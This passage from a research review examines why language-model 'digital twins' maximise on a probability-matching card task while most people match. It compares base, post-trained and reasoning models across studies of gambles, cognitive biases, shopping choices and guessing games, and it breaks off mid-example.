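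Changing the persona may not add much variation to a model's choices. Li and colleagues told GPT-4o to play as people of different ages, genders and ethnicities, and as risk-takers or cautious players. It still favoured the same deck in the Iowa task and the more common colour in the Cambridge task. The personas were short labels, tested on one model with ten runs each. A persona built from hundreds of one person's answers might have a larger effect.

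## How training and reasoning push models towards the best answer

The models in these experiments differ in size, maker and age, but most stick to one option far more consistently than people do. On the card problem, that option is also the right answer. Four things could push a model towards it: the post-training that turns a base model into an assistant, reasoning before answering, an inaccurate representation of how people choose, and memorised published discussions of the puzzle.

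### Before and after post-training

Binz and colleagues measured the effect of post-training by comparing base models with their post-trained versions. Their data set, Psych-201, contains transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. Each transcript covers one person's whole session in plain text, including the instructions, what the person saw and every response.

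The researchers didn't have the models take part in the experiments. They gave each model a transcript and recorded the probability it assigned to each response the person actually made, given everything that came before. The score is the average negative log-likelihood,

−(1/*N*) × Σ log *P*(response | transcript so far),

where *N* is the number of responses. Lower scores are better. With natural logarithms, a response that the model considered certain adds nothing to the sum, one it gave a 50% chance adds 0.69, and one it gave a 1% chance adds 4.6.

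A model that is confidently wrong therefore does very badly. Suppose that a third of the players in the card game maximise and the rest match exactly. A model that gives "1" a probability of 70% at every guess scores 0.53 on average. A model that gives it 99.9% predicts the maximisers almost perfectly, with a score near zero, but it scores 2.07 for the matchers, which brings its average to a much worse 1.38.

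Post-training worsened the scores in almost every comparison, in all three families of open models that the researchers tested (Qwen, Llama and Olmo). Cohen's *d* measures the size of the change as the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. It averaged 0.11 for models tuned to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models extended to handle images.

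These effects are below 0.2, the size psychologists usually call small. If the scores followed bell curves, a randomly chosen score from a post-trained model would be worse than one from its base model only 52–54% of the time. Nobody could predict from these figures that the share of maximisers in a population would rise from 36% to 100%.

But an average over hundreds of experiments can hide much larger effects in some of them. In the card example above, raising the probability from 70% to 99.9% gives a *d* of about 1.2 if each player has one score. Binz and colleagues found the largest effects in experiments on reasoning and on language. They suggest that base models pick up human shortcuts and biases from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. This would explain the twins' behaviour well, but the researchers offer it as an interpretation and did not test it separately.

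The gap has also grown in newer models. For instruction-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen, the average effect was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The post-trained models fell further behind their own base models at predicting people, but they didn't necessarily get worse, because the base models improved over the same period.

The plain transcript format doesn't explain the gap between base and post-trained models. It could favour base models, which have learned to continue text, so the researchers repeated the test with the chat format that each post-trained model normally uses. The scores got worse, most of all for Qwen3.

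### More certain, or wrong about people?

Post-training might make a model's probabilities more lopsided without changing which answer is most probable. Binz and colleagues checked this by counting how often each model's most probable answer was the one the person gave. Greater certainty alone would leave this accuracy unchanged. In experiments with a fixed set of options, the post-trained models were less accurate than their base models, so post-training must have changed some of their most probable answers.

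For the card problem, however, greater certainty could be enough to make a model maximise. In the example with a third of players maximising, both models give "1" the highest probability every time and are right about 80% of the guesses, but they differ in how high that probability is. A base model that gave "1" a 70% chance would produce some 2s when sampled, and its post-trained version could stop producing them without learning anything new about cards or people. So the accuracy check shows that post-training changes more than certainty across psychology experiments in general, but it can't show what happened on the card problem.

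The data set probably includes matching tasks, since the list of studies contains one called "Do children match described probabilities?" and another on how children learn probabilities. But the researchers group their results by broad areas, such as risky choice and reinforcement learning, and don't report these two studies separately. It may therefore be possible to calculate the most relevant number from the public data set.

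The reasoning models in this comparison also wrote no reasoning before each answer, because the researchers scored only the human responses in a fixed transcript. The effect of 0.14 therefore comes from the training that reasoning models receive, and any effect of written reasoning would be additional.

### Two kinds of model, three pairs of gambles

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik asked 20 models and 360 people in the United States to choose between gambles. They used three pairs, each in a version with gains and a version with losses. These are the versions with gains.

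| Option A | Option B | Average payoff of A | Average payoff of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 | $32.64 |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 | $3,500 |
| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 | $0.80 |

Some questions gave the model the odds and payoffs, as in the table, and others gave only a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. The researchers also varied the order of the options and whether the model had to explain its choice, which made 324 questions in all. They asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1, so that any mixed preferences could show up in the answers.

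They then compared each model's choices with those of an imaginary player who always picks the option with the higher average payoff. A correlation of 1 means that a model's choices rise and fall exactly with this player's from question to question. The three leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations between 0.86 and 1. Conversational models, which answer without reasoning at length, had correlations below 0.5, and people had a correlation of 0.14.

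People's score looks worse than it should. The researchers chose the kind of gambles on which people are known to depart from the highest average payoff, and some of these departures are sensible. In the second pair, turning down an 80% chance of $5,000 for a certain $3,500 is reasonable caution, and in the first pair the wrong choice costs 36 cents on average. With the cards, the right answer doesn't depend on attitudes to risk. A model that always chooses the highest average payoff will therefore be right about the cards but will misjudge a cautious person on the second pair.

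The conversational models weren't much closer to people. The highest correlation between a leading model and the human choices was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. Conversational models often changed their choice when the options changed places, and were more sensitive than people to whether a gamble involved gains or losses. Much of their failure to maximise came from errors unlike people's, so using a model that reasons less well isn't enough to make a simulation human-like.

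### Which part of the training matters

For a closer comparison, *Mind the (DH) Gap!* paired open models from the same family. It compared a standard Qwen2.5 model with one trained for mathematics, and the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 and Olmo 3 with their "thinking" versions. In each pair, the version with more training in mathematical reasoning behaved more like a payoff maximiser. The paper therefore concludes that mathematical reasoning is the likely source of the split between the two groups of models.

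These pairs don't show how that training works, because thinking models are trained differently and also write more before they answer, and either could cause the difference. Among the smaller Olmo models, the instruction-tuned version started from an early version of the thinking model. It had already learned from examples of reasoning, and further training as an ordinary assistant left it less consistent in choosing the higher payoff. Perhaps a model keeps the skill but no longer uses it when it answers directly.

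The researchers also tested Olmo 3 after each stage of post-training. When the odds were stated, the thinking models were already close to perfect maximisers after the first stage, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. The researchers found no systematic effect of the later stages, in which a model learns from preferences between answers and from rewards for correct ones. That finding fits the results for stated odds but not all the results for past payoffs, where one estimate of how strictly the smaller thinking model followed the payoffs rose from about 22 to 1,000 (the highest value allowed) after the second stage. None of the 20 models was a plain base model, so the study can't show how much the first stage changed them.

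When the researchers replaced stated odds with lists of past payoffs, every leading model maximised less and moved closer to the human choices. The change was modest for reasoning models and large for conversational ones. The card problem states its odds, which is the format in which models maximise most.

Most models chose the higher payoff more consistently when they had to add one sentence of explanation, but asking for a mathematical explanation often undid part of this gain. Several of the reasoning models hardly changed, presumably because they had already reasoned before writing the explanation.

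### The same model with thinking on and off

Some models can answer with or without written reasoning, so researchers can test the effect of reasoning while keeping the training the same. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) did this with the small Qwen3 models. They also compared thinking and instruction-tuned versions of other models.

They began with four rules, or axioms, that any player with a consistent set of preferences over gambles should obey:

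- Completeness requires a definite answer to every pair of options. The researchers asked each question twice with the options in a different order, and the answer had to stay the same.
- Transitivity rules out circles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.
- Continuity requires that a good enough chance of something better can make up for the risk of something worse. The researchers compared $20 for certain with a gamble between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 in steps of five percentage points. A consistent player should switch to the gamble once and never switch back.
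- Independence means that adding the same extra possibility to both options shouldn't reverse a preference.

Models with thinking switched on followed the rules more often than models without it. A person who matches on the cards would do poorly on such a test, because they answer the same question differently from one shuffle to the next. Anything that makes a model more consistent should therefore make matching less likely.

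Part of the improvement could come from models following instructions better, since the questions about continuity and independence told the model to maximise its monetary gain. But Tak and colleagues also ran a task that stated no goal. Each question offered a choice between a certain amount and a gamble, for instance $20 for sure or a 40% chance of $55. That gamble is worth $22 on average, and across the task the gambles' average values ranged from 15% below to 15% above the certain amount.

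Without thinking, the models' choices often barely depended on which option was worth more, but with thinking on, Qwen3's choices changed sharply at the point where the two were worth the same. So a thinking model may maximise even without the card problem's sentence about wanting as much money as possible. The evidence comes from small open models (the Qwen3 models had 4 and 8 billion parameters) and from single gambles instead of a run of ten guesses.

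The written reasoning gives a hint of why. When a Qwen3 model had to choose between receiving $20 and receiving $30, its reasoning kept returning to what the question might be testing and which answer the user expected. It ended in favour of "Indifferent", on the grounds that an AI can't receive money. This is a single odd example, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always show what determines its answer. Still, the card problem has a correct answer, and a model that treats even a question about preferences as a test will look for it.

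Reasoning can't be necessary for maximising on the cards, however. The first digital twins ran on GPT-4.1-mini, which is not a reasoning model, and Zhang and Ma didn't ask their models to reason in writing before answering. Yet the larger GPT-4.1 was one of the conversational models that correlated only weakly with the payoff maximiser in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*. The cards are probably easier than the gambles. A player has to multiply odds by payoffs to compare an 80% chance of $5,000 with $3,500, but only has to notice that seven is more than three to guess the top card.

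### When reasoning makes models more human

*Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict all this, because it found that models behaved more like people when they reasoned at length.

Their game has four buttons. One shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red or green with equal chances. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds to gather evidence, with some buttons unavailable in each round, and then names the button that favours red. The researchers compared about 30 models with 46 people who each played 100 games. People named the right button about 61% of the time, roughly as often as the best model, compared with 25% for random guessing.

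The researchers then estimated how each player turned beliefs into a final choice. If a player with no favourite button thinks button *i* is the right one with probability *b*ᵢ, it names that button with probability proportional to *b*ᵢ^*κ*. This is the same rule as for temperature, with *κ* in place of 1/*T*. A player with *κ* = 0 guesses at random, and one with a very high *κ* almost always names the button it thinks most likely to be right. Setting *κ* = 1 gives probability matching applied to the player's own beliefs.

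The table gives the estimates for some of the players. The last two columns show how often a player with the same *κ* would pick the likelier of two options if they believed the odds were 70 to 30.

| Player | *κ*, little or no reasoning | *κ*, long reasoning | Picks the 70% option, little or no reasoning | Picks the 70% option, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.57 | 2.34 | 62% | 88% |
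| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.23 | 1.38 | 55% | 76% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.98 | 1.66 | 70% | 80% |
| Grok 3 mini | 1.97 | 2.15 | 84% | 86% |

Of the two estimates for people, 1.18 appears to be for the lower three quarters of players and 1.70 for the top quarter. In the 70–30 example, these groups would pick the likelier option 73% and 81% of the time, respectively.

Longer reasoning raised *κ* in all eight models that were tested both with and without it. Seven started below the typical person's *κ*, and all eight ended above it. As in the studies of gambles, reasoning makes models choose the most likely option more reliably. In this game, that makes them more like people, because most of them start closer to random guessing than people do and because the game rewards something people do fairly well. On the card problem, where most people don't choose the best answer, the same effect would make a model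 less like them.

Zhang and Ma used gpt-oss-120b for their digital twins, and the model was also tested in the button game. With little reasoning, its final choices in that game were almost exactly in proportion to its estimated beliefs, but the twins maximised every time in the card task. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a low *κ* can come from a confused interpretation of the evidence as well as from a tendency to match, and the card task states the odds, so there is no evidence to interpret.

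A model can also reach a high *κ* without long reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 did so with a *κ* of 2.41, higher than any model that reasoned at length.

### A flattering picture of people

The studies so far mostly concern what models choose for themselves, or how well they predict a response in a transcript. A twin instead has to work out what a particular person would choose. It could reason well and still give the wrong answer if it assumes people are more sensible than they are.

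Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, found this error in models up to GPT-4o. They used 9,831 choices between two gambles from a large data set that records what share of people picked each option. They asked the models to predict one person's choice, predict the share of people choosing each option, or choose as if they were a participant.

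When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what one person would do, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the higher average payoff. For people's real choices, the correlation was 0.48. The model's correlation was similar (0.90) when the researchers asked it to act as a person and make the choice itself. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of only 0.28 with the higher payoff, and they were also poor predictions of what people chose.

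Step-by-step reasoning improved predictions of which gamble more people would prefer but worsened estimates of how many would prefer it. With Meta's Llama 3 70B, for example, the correlation between predicted and real choices rose from 0.53 to 0.61, but the typical error in the predicted share grew from about 34 to 40 percentage points. On a sample of 1,000 problems, reasoning led to the same answer each time, even at a temperature of 0.7. If 60% of people choose a gamble, a model that picks it every time correctly identifies the majority's choice but overestimates its share by 40 percentage points. The twins made a larger error on the cards because most people didn't maximise there.

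GPT-4o could simulate less rational players. When Liu and colleagues asked it to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers followed the payoffs less closely and came closer to the real human choices. Apparently the word "human" itself led the model to simulate a careful calculator. That stereotype is misleading here, because baboons maximised much more than people did in the experiments by Saldana and colleagues.

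The mistake may come from how people write and how they think about each other. Liu and colleagues point out that editors remove errors from books and articles before models are trained on them. People also tend to assume that others choose rationally. In a second task, models and people saw someone choose among sets of objects and judged what that person liked. GPT-4o's judgements correlated with people's at 0.97. A model's output can therefore match what people expect of each other without matching how they behave, and a simulated person who always acts sensibly may seem convincing to readers.

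These models are now old, and their successors may predict people better, but the newer evidence is indirect. The gap between base and post-trained models grew in newer models, up to Qwen3.5, which gives no reason to expect the problem to disappear by itself. DeepSeek V4-Flash, whose twins came closest to people on the rest of Zhang and Ma's survey, still maximised on the card task almost every time.

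It remains unclear whether the twins maximised because the model's estimate of how people play was wrong or because their answers didn't draw on such an estimate. It would help to ask the model how many of 100 Americans playing the card game would write down ten 1s. If it answers about 36 and its twins still maximise every time, its estimate is accurate but isn't used in the simulation. If it answers 90, the estimate itself is wrong.

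### Why knowing about matching doesn't produce it

Psychologists have written about probability matching since the 1950s, so the models' training data very probably covers it. One might therefore expect a model to recognise the card problem and give the answer the problem is famous for. In the same survey, the twins did reproduce some other well-known human errors.

An article that reports probability matching usually explains why it is a mistake. A model that has learned from the discussion has learned both the common answer and the right one, and its training favours the right one. Similarly, someone who has read about the bat-and-ball problem is more likely to say that the ball costs five cents, even if they would have wrongly said ten before.

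The published finding is also about groups, whereas each twin simulates one person. The fact that about a third of people maximise doesn't show which twins should, and most models are bad at varying their answers in the right proportions across replies.

Models may maximise partly because they remember the answer. If all seven models behind the twins had learned the solution to this puzzle from similar texts, they would all give it, whatever their general ability. Gambles provide some evidence that models don't need to remember a particular answer. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* changed classic pairs of gambles from behavioural economics to make memorised answers less useful, and the leading reasoning models still followed the payoffs closely. But the changes were mild, and a model could apply a familiar solution to slightly different numbers.

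A disguised version of the card game would be a better test. It could replace the deck with a ferry that leaves from one of two piers, use odds of 64 to 36 and avoid the original's vocabulary. If a model maximised on the original and matched on the disguised version, memory would be the likely cause. If it maximised on both, it would have to rely on something more general.

### The same cards at three stages of training

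None of the five studies in this section compares the base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of one model on the card problem. This comparison would help to separate the causes, because each should produce a different pattern. In the table, "mixed" means that some replies maximise and others match, as happens among people.

| Base model | Instruction-tuned | Reasoning | Likely cause of the maximising |
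|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Always ten 1s | Always ten 1s | Ordinary post-training |
| Mixed | Mixed | Always ten 1s | Reasoning, or the training for it |
| Always ten 1s | Always ten 1s | Always ten 1s | The wording, or the text the base model learned from |

Olmo 3 would be a good model to test because its makers have released versions from several stages of training. Binz and colleagues used its base models, and the study of gambles used its later versions. A model like Qwen3, which can answer with or without reasoning first, would also let researchers test the effect of reasoning while holding training constant.

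A base model doesn't follow instructions reliably, so the researchers would have to present the problem as a transcript. They could print a participant's earlier survey answers, then the card problem, and let the model continue with the ten guesses. They should give this text to all three versions, and also give it to the post-trained ones in their usual chat format.

The experimenters would need to sample at a temperature of 1 and keep whole replies, not just the overall share of 1s. They should also record the probability of each guess to see whether post-training had only exaggerated a preference the base model already had.

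The experiment would need only a few dozen replies from each version of the model to tell the human mix from uniform maximising, and a few hundred to show whether the replies that don't maximise contain exactly seven 1s. If a version maximised as often as people do, the chance of ten separate replies all consisting of ten 1s would be 0.36¹⁰, or about 1 in 27,000.

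## Other tests of rationality in language models

If training for correct answers makes models maximise on the cards, it should also help them avoid other well-known human mistakes. The survey with the card and die problems also included 15 other classic judgement experiments, and Toubia and colleagues tested the twins on all of them. The twins avoided some human mistakes and repeated others, and on one problem they erred in the opposite direction from people.

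### Fifteen more experiments

In 11 of these experiments, each person saw only one version of a question. The bias appears when researchers compare the average answers to different versions, so a single answer usually isn't a mistake. In the other four, everyone answered the same questions.

The table shows what people in the survey did and whether twins on GPT-4.1-mini did the same. The last column shows how many of the six models that Zhang and Ma tested later had twins that fully reproduced the human pattern.

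| Experiment | What people did | GPT-4.1-mini twins | Later models, of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates | Thought someone more likely to be an engineer if the group had 70 engineers instead of 30 | Yes | 2 |
| Outcome bias | Rated a doctor's decision to operate more highly if the operation succeeded | No | 4 |
| Sunk cost | Planned more purchases after spending money they couldn't get back | Reversed | 1 |
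| Allais problem | Switched between a safer and a riskier lottery when a change that shouldn't matter was made to both | No | 3 |
| Framing | Took more risks when the question described losses instead of gains | Yes | 1 |
| Linda problem | Thought a woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller | Yes | 6 |
| Anchoring | Gave higher estimates after seeing a higher number | Partly | 3 |
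| Savings | Were readier to drive to a store for a discount that was a larger share of the price | Yes | 5 |
| Myside bias | Were readier to ban a German car in America than an American car in Germany | Yes | 1 |
| Less is more | Found a gamble more attractive when it included a possible loss | Yes | 3 |
| Price of risk | Demanded more money to accept a risk than they would pay to remove it | Yes | 5 |
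| False consensus | Overestimated public support for policies they favoured | Yes | 6 |
| Risk and benefit | Judged riskier things to be less beneficial, for three items out of four | Partly | 0 |
| Omission bias | Often refused a vaccine that was less deadly than the disease | No | 1 |
| Denominator neglect | Often chose a tray with more winning marbles but worse odds | Yes | 1 |

A "yes" means that the twins' answers differed in the same direction as people's, not that the difference was as large.

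In one of the two anchoring questions, people estimated how many African countries belong to the United Nations after seeing a high or a low number. The number influenced people but not the twins, 98.8% of whom gave the correct answer, 54. But the twins gave higher estimates of the tallest redwood's height after seeing a higher number.

The twins were as unanimous on the Allais problem as they were on the cards, but here they all chose the safer lottery in both versions. This satisfies the independence rule, which many people break, but it doesn't maximise the average payoff. In the classic problem, the riskier lottery pays more on average in both versions.

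The vaccine problem describes a flu that kills 10% of the people it affects and a vaccine that kills 5% of those who take it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of the twins. Refusing isn't necessarily a mistake, because if the 10% applies only to people who catch the flu, anyone with less than a 50% chance of catching it is safer without the vaccine.

Toubia and colleagues suggest that the twins may trust doctors more than people do. All the twins approved of the doctor's decision to operate, whether or not the operation succeeded. The researchers also suspect that models have trouble expressing conservative views on polarised subjects such as vaccination. In the same survey, about 45% of people supported more deportations, while 74% of the twins opposed them. The low refusal rate may therefore have little to do with comparing 5% and 10%.

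On the sunk-cost problem, the twins planned fewer purchases if they had already spent money. A rational buyer would ignore the money already spent and plan the same number either way, so the twins' answers matched neither rational behaviour nor people's answers. The twins also made an error that people did not when asked whether they would buy various products. People bought less as prices rose, but the twins' demand did not fall steadily from a price of zero, because they responded oddly to free products.

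### How the pattern changes with the model

Zhang and Ma's models reproduced from 5 (Gemma-4-31B-it) to 11 (DeepSeek V4-Flash) of 16 human patterns, including probability matching. By the same count, twins on GPT-4.1-mini would reproduce about nine.

Zhang and Ma's models also differed in which human patterns they reproduced. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen 2.5 Max showed the framing effect, but the other five models didn't. Three models broke the independence rule on the Allais problem, as people do, and only V4-Flash reproduced the human sunk-cost effect. A researcher who tested only one of these models could have reached quite different conclusions, depending on the model, about which biases language models share with people.

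The results for all seven models agreed in only three of the 16 experiments. Every model reproduced the human results on the Linda problem and false consensus. The third experiment was on probability matching, the only human pattern that no model reproduced even in part. The card and die result is therefore an extreme case and a poor guide to how twins behave on other problems.

Some of the scores depend on how strictly a match with human answers is defined. On the base-rate problem, all six later models gave lower estimates for the group with 30 engineers, as people did, but Zhang and Ma credit only two of them with the human pattern. Three of the other four often just repeated the proportion stated in the question.

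### Questions about beliefs and questions about preferences

A 2023 paper by Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski reported that human-like errors emerged in earlier language models and then disappeared in ChatGPT. Later work found that this trend depends on the kind of question.

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) put 16 questions from psychology to 12 models released between 2022 and 2024. Six questions were about preferences, such as attitudes to risk and to waiting, and ten were about beliefs, such as how much one can learn from a small sample. Each model answered each question 100 times, without a persona. The researchers classed each answer as rational, human-like (the mistake most people make) or "other".

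One preference question has two parts. In the first, you receive $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, you receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both parts offer the same final amounts, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain amount in the first part and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 of their answers.

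The table covers each company's largest model and shows the number of questions on which more than half of the model's answers were clearly of one kind.

| Model | Preferences: mostly rational, of 6 | Preferences: mostly human-like, of 6 | Beliefs: mostly rational, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 3 | 5 |

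Newer models gave a higher share of rational answers than older models from the same companies on questions about beliefs (by 41 percentage points), but a lower share on questions about preferences (by 23 points). Larger models were also more rational than smaller ones on belief questions (by 24 points) and less rational on preference questions (by 33 points).

There were only six preference questions, so one or two unusual ones could change the result considerably. Repeating each question 100 times helps little, because the models mostly gave the same answer each time. In 18 of the 24 pairings of a large model with a preference question, all 100 answers fell into the same category. For example, all four large models avoided unknown odds every time, as most people do. Even when the models made a mistake that people also make, they made it more uniformly than people would.

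Calling an answer "rational" also involves a judgement about risk. In the two-part question above, Bini and colleagues classify taking the certain amount both times as rational, but gambling both times as "other". The two options have the same average payoff, so someone who likes risk could gamble both times without being inconsistent.

Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback made newer models' preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power improved their beliefs. They didn't test either idea. The trend towards human-like preferences may not have lasted. None of their 12 models was a reasoning model, and the leading reasoning models in the study of gambles by Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik followed average payoffs closely.

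Simple role-play had little effect on how rationally the models answered. When the researchers told the models to think as real-world retail investors, the share of rational answers to preference questions fell by about four percentage points, and answers about beliefs showed no clear change. Telling them to think as rational investors raised both shares by three or four points. But when the researchers added a summary of common human mistakes and told the models to avoid them, the share of rational answers to three questions about risk fell by about 29 points.

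The study also tested forecasting. In one task, each new value in a series was a fraction *ρ* of the last value plus random noise. If *ρ* is 0.4 and the last value was 50, the best forecast is 20. People tend to forecast as if *ρ* were higher, so they might say 35. Small models made the same mistake, while large ones were nearly right about the next value. The large models still overestimated *ρ* when they forecast five steps ahead, and also when the researchers told them the general formula behind the series.

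### Why the same jam looks different in a different shop

Preferences can reasonably depend on context more than beliefs can. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) tested whether context affects models' shopping choices as a theory of human choice predicts. Twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, chose between a standard and a premium version of everyday products in 140,000 trials.

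In the theory, which comes from Bordalo and colleagues, a shopper first decides what kind of purchase this is. Jam might be a treat in a farm shop and a staple in a convenience store. The category then determines how much weight the shopper gives to quality and price. If *q* is quality, *p* is price and the two weights are *a* and *b*, the shopper values a jar at

*aq* − *bp*,

and chooses the jar with the higher value. If the premium jam scores 20 points higher on quality and costs $4 more, the shopper buys it when 20*a* is greater than 4*b*, which means that each point of quality is worth more than 20 cents to them. Thinking of jam as a treat should raise *a* relative to *b*.

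The researchers added a sentence or two to each question to suggest either a treat or a practical purchase. All 12 models chose the premium product more often when the text suggested a treat. On average they were more than twice as likely to choose it, so at this level their behaviour matched the theory's predictions about people.

To test whether the models had changed the weights they gave to price and quality, the researchers varied both for the premium product and measured how strongly the choices responded. The treat wording should make a shopper less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. Both changes occurred in only 26% of the combinations of model and wording, and the opposite of both occurred in 12%. If each change were equally likely to go either way, both would go the expected way 25% of the time. The models seem to have reached human-like choices in some other way.

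The models still responded sensibly to price and quality. Doubling the premium product's relative price reduced how often they chose it by 15 percentage points, and doubling its relative quality increased this by 44 points. But neither greater size nor reasoning before answering reliably made the models less sensitive to context. The largest Gemma 3 model was about three times as sensitive as the smallest, and reasoning made two of the four Qwen3 models more sensitive.

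Sun and colleagues compared the models with the theory and with earlier research on shoppers, not with people who answered the same questions. The study therefore can't show whether the models reacted more or less strongly than people. It does show that these models don't always give the same answer when the choice is a matter of taste.

### When the best answer depends on other people

In a guessing game, each player chooses a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If everyone guessed at random, the average would be about 50, so a player who expects this should guess 33. If everyone follows that reasoning, the best guess falls to 22, and each further round of reasoning lowers it again. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) gives these steps and the game's equilibrium, which is for everyone to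 guess 0. In an equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only their own choice.

Dolan (2026), in *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI*, describes a beauty contest experiment by Alekseenko, Dagaev, Paklina and Parshakov that compared five models with people from earlier studies. People's average guess was 36.73, while the models' averages ranged from 2.80 to 22.24. The human average seems fairly stable, since people in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) averaged 36.56, although an earlier group playing the same game averaged 43.93.

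The models' guesses were closer to equilibrium, but this would not necessarily help them win. If the average guess is 36.73, the winning number is about 24.5. The model that averaged 22.24 would do well against such players, while the one that averaged 2.80 would usually lose to someone who guessed 25. Maximising is the best strategy in the card task whatever anyone else does, but 0 is a good guess in the guessing game only if the other players also guess very low. A model that guesses 0 against ordinary people has overestimated them.

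In the two-player version, a player who chooses 0 can't lose. The average of two guesses lies halfway between them, and two thirds of the average is lower still, so the lower guess is always closer to the target. According to Dolan, the models usually guessed low, but none of them gave this argument.

Within the Llama family, the smallest models guessed as high as people or higher, while the largest guessed close to zero. A small model can look human here just by guessing at random, since random guesses average 50. The models also guessed higher when the prompt described a player who scores badly on the cognitive reflection test, a label that the twins' personas did not contain.

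*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review comparing models with people in other games, finds models to be fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium. In the dictator game, one player divides some money and the other has to accept the result. A selfish player would keep everything, and people typically give away 20–30%, but the review cites a study in which GPT-3.5 was fairer than people. Maximising one's own payoff can't explain this generosity. Perhaps models lean towards answers that their training treats as good, and in the card task the good answer is also the profitable one.

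### Sorting the tasks by what they demand

Zhang and Ma suggest that twins avoid a bias when they can recall the relevant fact, but reproduce the bias when a story's wording makes the wrong answer seem typical. One can extend this idea by sorting the survey's tasks into four groups: those with an answer that a person can calculate, those that ask for a fact, those that ask for a preference with no correct answer, and those that depend on how a story or description sounds.

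The table applies this sorting to all seven models, so each task counts seven times. It treats the two anchoring questions separately. It leaves out the base-rate problem because people in the survey didn't show the classic bias, and the risk-and-benefit problem because its four items gave mixed results.

| What the task demands | Tasks | Human pattern reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| A calculation | Cards and die, vaccine, marble trays | 3 of 21 |
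| A fact | African countries, redwood | 10 of 14 |
| A preference | Allais, framing, sunk cost, savings, price of risk | 18 of 35 |
| A judgement shaped by wording | Linda, doctor's decision, car ban, less is more, false consensus | 24 of 35 |

Models reproduced human patterns least often when the task had an answer they could calculate. The tasks were grouped after the results were known, which makes this pattern look stronger than it would in a fair test, and some tasks could fit more than one group. But the results from Bini and colleagues, which were not used to form the groups, show a similar pattern. The four largest models they tested were mostly rational in 31 of 40 cases on belief questions, most of which have a correct answer, and in 5 of 24 cases on preference questions.

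The two questions about facts fit the idea less well. The number that all seven models saw before estimating the height of the tallest redwood influenced their answers, although that height is easy to look up. Models may recall the height less confidently than the number of African countries, because published heights of the tree vary, while the number of countries is a whole number that rarely changes. Knowledge can't explain everything, since the three DeepSeek models in Zhang and Ma's results showed anchoring even on the African question.

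Results on the Linda problem seem to contradict the sorting, probably because the experiments presented the problem differently. All seven models behind the twins reproduced the human pattern, but the four large models tested by Bini and colleagues answered their version correctly every time. In the twin survey, one group judged how likely Linda was to be a bank teller and another judged how likely she was to be a feminist bank teller, so nobody had to compare the two. A question that puts both options side by side has a logical answer, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The same story can therefore call for a judgement or a calculation, depending on whether the options appear together.

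The marble trays are the most revealing exception. The task is to pick the tray with the better odds, which is as easy to calculate as the best guess on the cards. Yet twins on GPT-4.1-mini and V4-Flash made the human mistake often enough to count as reproducing it. A model that prefers whatever is more numerous would make this mistake, because the worse tray has more winning marbles, but would still get the cards right, because there are more 1s than 2s. These two models may therefore have maximised on the cards without comparing expected payoffs. The other five avoided the mistake on both problems, so this shortcut is less likely to explain their results.

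### Correct answers and consistent answers

A model is consistent if its answer stays the same when only the wording or the order of the options changes. Some questions have no best answer, and even when there is one, a consistent answer may not be it. For example, a person who matches on every version of the card problem is consistent but wins less on average than they could.

Models that give uniform answers score well on tests of consistency. The twins on GPT-4.1-mini passed the Allais test because they all chose the safer lottery, and their approval of the doctor hardly depended on the outcome because they all approved. The three DeepSeek models avoided the framing effect by staying cautious whether the question described gains or losses. These results could come from weighing each version carefully or from always preferring the cautious option.

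In shopping tasks, each of the models' choices was defensible, but the choices changed with the context even when the products stayed the same. Such a change is sometimes reasonable, since a person buying a treat may want better jam. Changing a choice only because the options are in a different order is harder to defend, and the conversational models in the study of gambles often did this.

Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, cite evidence that larger and more recent models have sharper and more stable preferences. They also cite a study in which models were more easily swayed by nudges than people were. These findings are compatible, because a model may make the same choice when someone rephrases a question but change its choice when the new wording hints at what to choose.

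## What uniform maximising does to a simulation

Twins that all give the same answer can still score well at imitating people who disagree with one another, because researchers usually average over many separate answers. On the card problem, most separate guesses agree even when most strategies differ.

### A stylised example

Suppose 100 people play the card game and 36 of them maximise, as in the survey. For simplicity, assume the other 64 all match exactly. Each person's digital twin writes ten 1s.

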